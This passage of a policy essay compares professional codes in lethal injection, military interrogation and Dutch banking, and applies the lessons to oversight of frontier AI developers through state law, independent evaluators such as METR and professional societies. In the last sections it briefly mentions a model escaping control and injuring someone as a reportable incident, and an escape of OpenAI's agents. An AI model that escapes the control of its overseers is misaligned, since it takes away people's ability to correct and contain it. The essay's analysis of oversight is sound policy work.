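Missouri was less strict about who carried out its lethal injections. According to the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Taylor v. Crawford* (2007), a surgeon mixed the drugs and inserted the line, and prison staff without medical training gave the injections. The surgeon had dyslexia and sometimes halved the dose of anaesthetic without telling the prison director. An expert witness testified that no American hospital would employ him as an anaesthesiologist. The court still upheld the state's method, and Alper reports that Missouri soon found a new doctor to oversee it.

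The two states differed mostly in what the courts required. When a judge required a licensed professional, a refusal stopped the execution. Elsewhere, prisons used whoever was willing. In *Lethal Injection*, Bonchek (2007), a doctor who opposes the death penalty, blames the profession's ban for leaving executions to "inconsistently qualified technicians" using outdated methods.

The supply of drugs followed much the same course. Sodium thiopental, the anaesthetic in the standard mixture, became unavailable in the United States because of its use in executions (Zivot, 2012, *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness*). States found substitutes, and both Texas and Tennessee used pentobarbital in the autumn of 2026. The Tennessee prisoner survived two doses (Miller and Mesa, 2026, *Map of States With Most Executions*). By 2 September that year, the country had carried out 24 executions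 and scheduled ten more (Lotz, 2026, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*).

### Psychologists and military interrogations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American forces used psychologists to advise interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that this work could be ethical, as long as psychologists took no part in torture. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the military or the intelligence agencies.

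In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association, which represents medical doctors, declared that its members should not take part directly in interrogations. Within weeks, Pentagon officials responded that they would try to use only psychologists, whose professional society was more accommodating.

In 2008, members of the psychologists' association voted, by about 59 per cent, to bar colleagues from working at sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights body. The association did little to enforce the vote. In 2015 it published a review it had commissioned from David Hoffman, a former prosecutor, who found that its officials had worked with the Defense Department to keep the ethical guidelines no stricter than the department wanted. The association wanted the favour of the department, which employed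 many psychologists. Of the three cases, this one provides the best evidence for the goodwill explanation.

The association's council then voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. Within months the military had withdrawn them from much of their work at Guantánamo, citing the new rule. So a society's rule changed what a powerful institution did, even though no state penalty enforced it. But the change came more than a decade after the worst abuses, when the government had already given up the harshest methods and had few detainees left to question.

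The American Psychological Association appears to have expelled nobody over the interrogations. Its ethics committee took about seven years to close a complaint against John Leso, an army psychologist who had advised interrogators at Guantánamo, and brought no charges. James Mitchell, who helped design the CIA's interrogation programme, had resigned his membership, so the association could not discipline him. The Texas licensing board had power over him but dismissed a complaint. The CIA had paid the company he formed with a partner $81 million, so losing his membership would hardly have deterred him.

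### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands tried something close to compulsory membership. Since April 2015 the law has required nearly everyone who works for a Dutch bank, about 90,000 people, to take an oath or make an equivalent promise. Bankers promise to put the customer's interests at the centre of their work, to weigh them against those of shareholders, employees and society, and to obey the law and the industry's code of conduct. They also submit to a disciplinary tribunal that can reprimand them, fine them up to €25,000 or bar them from the industry for up to three years. A foundation set up by the banks runs the tribunal.

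On paper, this meets most of the five conditions. The rule covers everybody, the tribunal has clear jurisdiction, and a three-year ban is a serious penalty. The tribunal has used these powers, mostly against individual employees who looked up an acquaintance's account, forged a signature or stole money. Banks can easily replace such employees and usually want to.

Detection is weak because most cases come from the banks themselves. A bank will report a clerk who snoops on customers, but it has little reason to report a director for carrying out its own strategy. In 2018 ING, the largest Dutch bank, paid €775 million to settle a criminal case brought by public prosecutors over its failure, for years, to stop customers laundering money. The case pushed ING to improve its controls, but the tribunal appears not to have disciplined any member of its board over the failure.

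A compulsory code for AI developers could easily follow the same pattern. Anthropic or OpenAI would report an engineer who leaked a model's weights, and might well support her expulsion, but would probably not report a manager who launched a model on the company's orders.

### The employer's freedom to go ahead

Optional membership is a weakness, but the Dutch oath shows that removing that weakness is not enough. Having a client does not guarantee restraint either. Doctors have the clearest duty to an individual of any profession, and some used that duty to justify attending executions. Agreement among professionals did not produce enforcement, and the AMA's ban had been in place for decades when its critics went to court. Goodwill explains much about how the psychologists' rule was written, but less about the doctors, whose society openly opposed the state and lost.

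The explanation that best fits all three cases is that the employer has the power to decide. Prisons, the military and banks carried on for as long as they could lawfully do without the professionals who objected. Refusal worked quickly only in California, where a court had ruled that the act could not go ahead without a professional taking part. No law makes a frontier developer's work depend on a computing professional's consent in this way, and proposals for licensing try to fill that gap.

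Unlike the states that wanted executions, frontier developers cannot change the law themselves, which is one point in the computing societies' favour. Several of those states changed the law to protect the doctors who helped. If a legislature ever adopted a computing society's norm, a developer would have to lobby against it in public and might lose.

### What reaches developers now

State law already regulates frontier developers directly. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois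 law takes effect at the same time.

SB 53 would affect a manager who wants to launch a frontier model despite a failed bioweapons test. The company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it releases the model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If it rewrote its safety policy shortly beforehand to allow the launch, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ACM would not require a member who helped rewrite the policy to explain the change to anyone.

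The laws still leave the main decision to the company, which writes its own framework and chooses the thresholds. Companies must report incidents such as deaths, stolen weights or a model that escapes control and injures someone, but a failed test before release is not in itself a reportable incident. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably deter companies more than the fine does.

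Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

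METR used its access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress in its own safety policy, based on what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR's assessment led to this announcement, but no professional society's committee could have made such an assessment, because it would never have seen the data.

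The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify independently. The five sponsors, legislators from California, New York and Illinois, addressed the companies because those companies "have the technical expertise". The statement doesn't mention any professional society.

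### People, methods and judgements

The societies could still help make these arrangements work, most simply by supplying people. Four evaluation organisations cannot provide evaluators for every developer for long, and state officials will need somebody to read the incident reports. A society that kept a list of independent experts for whistleblower cases could also draw on it for this work. IEEE-USA already places engineers with Congress and could do the same with the offices in Sacramento and Albany that receive the reports.

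The societies are better suited to developing methods. Three states will soon collect incident reports under separate laws, and the reports will be of little use for spotting trends if each developer describes incidents differently. An IEEE working group could write a common form, with worked examples of what to report and how to describe a near miss. The group could start from published incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, without needing access to confidential information. Developers might well welcome a form that satisfied all three states.

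Somebody should judge whether the redactions in an evaluator's report are really narrow. A society could add most by doing this, though it would also meet the most resistance. An evaluator that depends on the company for access is badly placed to contest each deleted paragraph, and the public cannot see what was deleted. The ACM could appoint two or three readers, bound to secrecy and without ties to any developer, to compare the full report with the published one and state whether the deletions were justified. Both the company and the evaluator would have to agree, but a company that expects its redactions to survive scrutiny has little reason to refuse.

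*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more ambitious role, in which a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that choose to join. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its standards.

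This would give a society a penalty that a frontier developer would try hard to avoid, which no society has now. It would also make the society dependent on the companies it certified, which could move to a more lenient body if the law allowed several. The psychologists' association softened its rules for an employer that had much less power over it than these companies would have over the society. IEEE-USA would have a further difficulty, because in its 2023 position it asked for laws that stop AI developers from gaining immunity.
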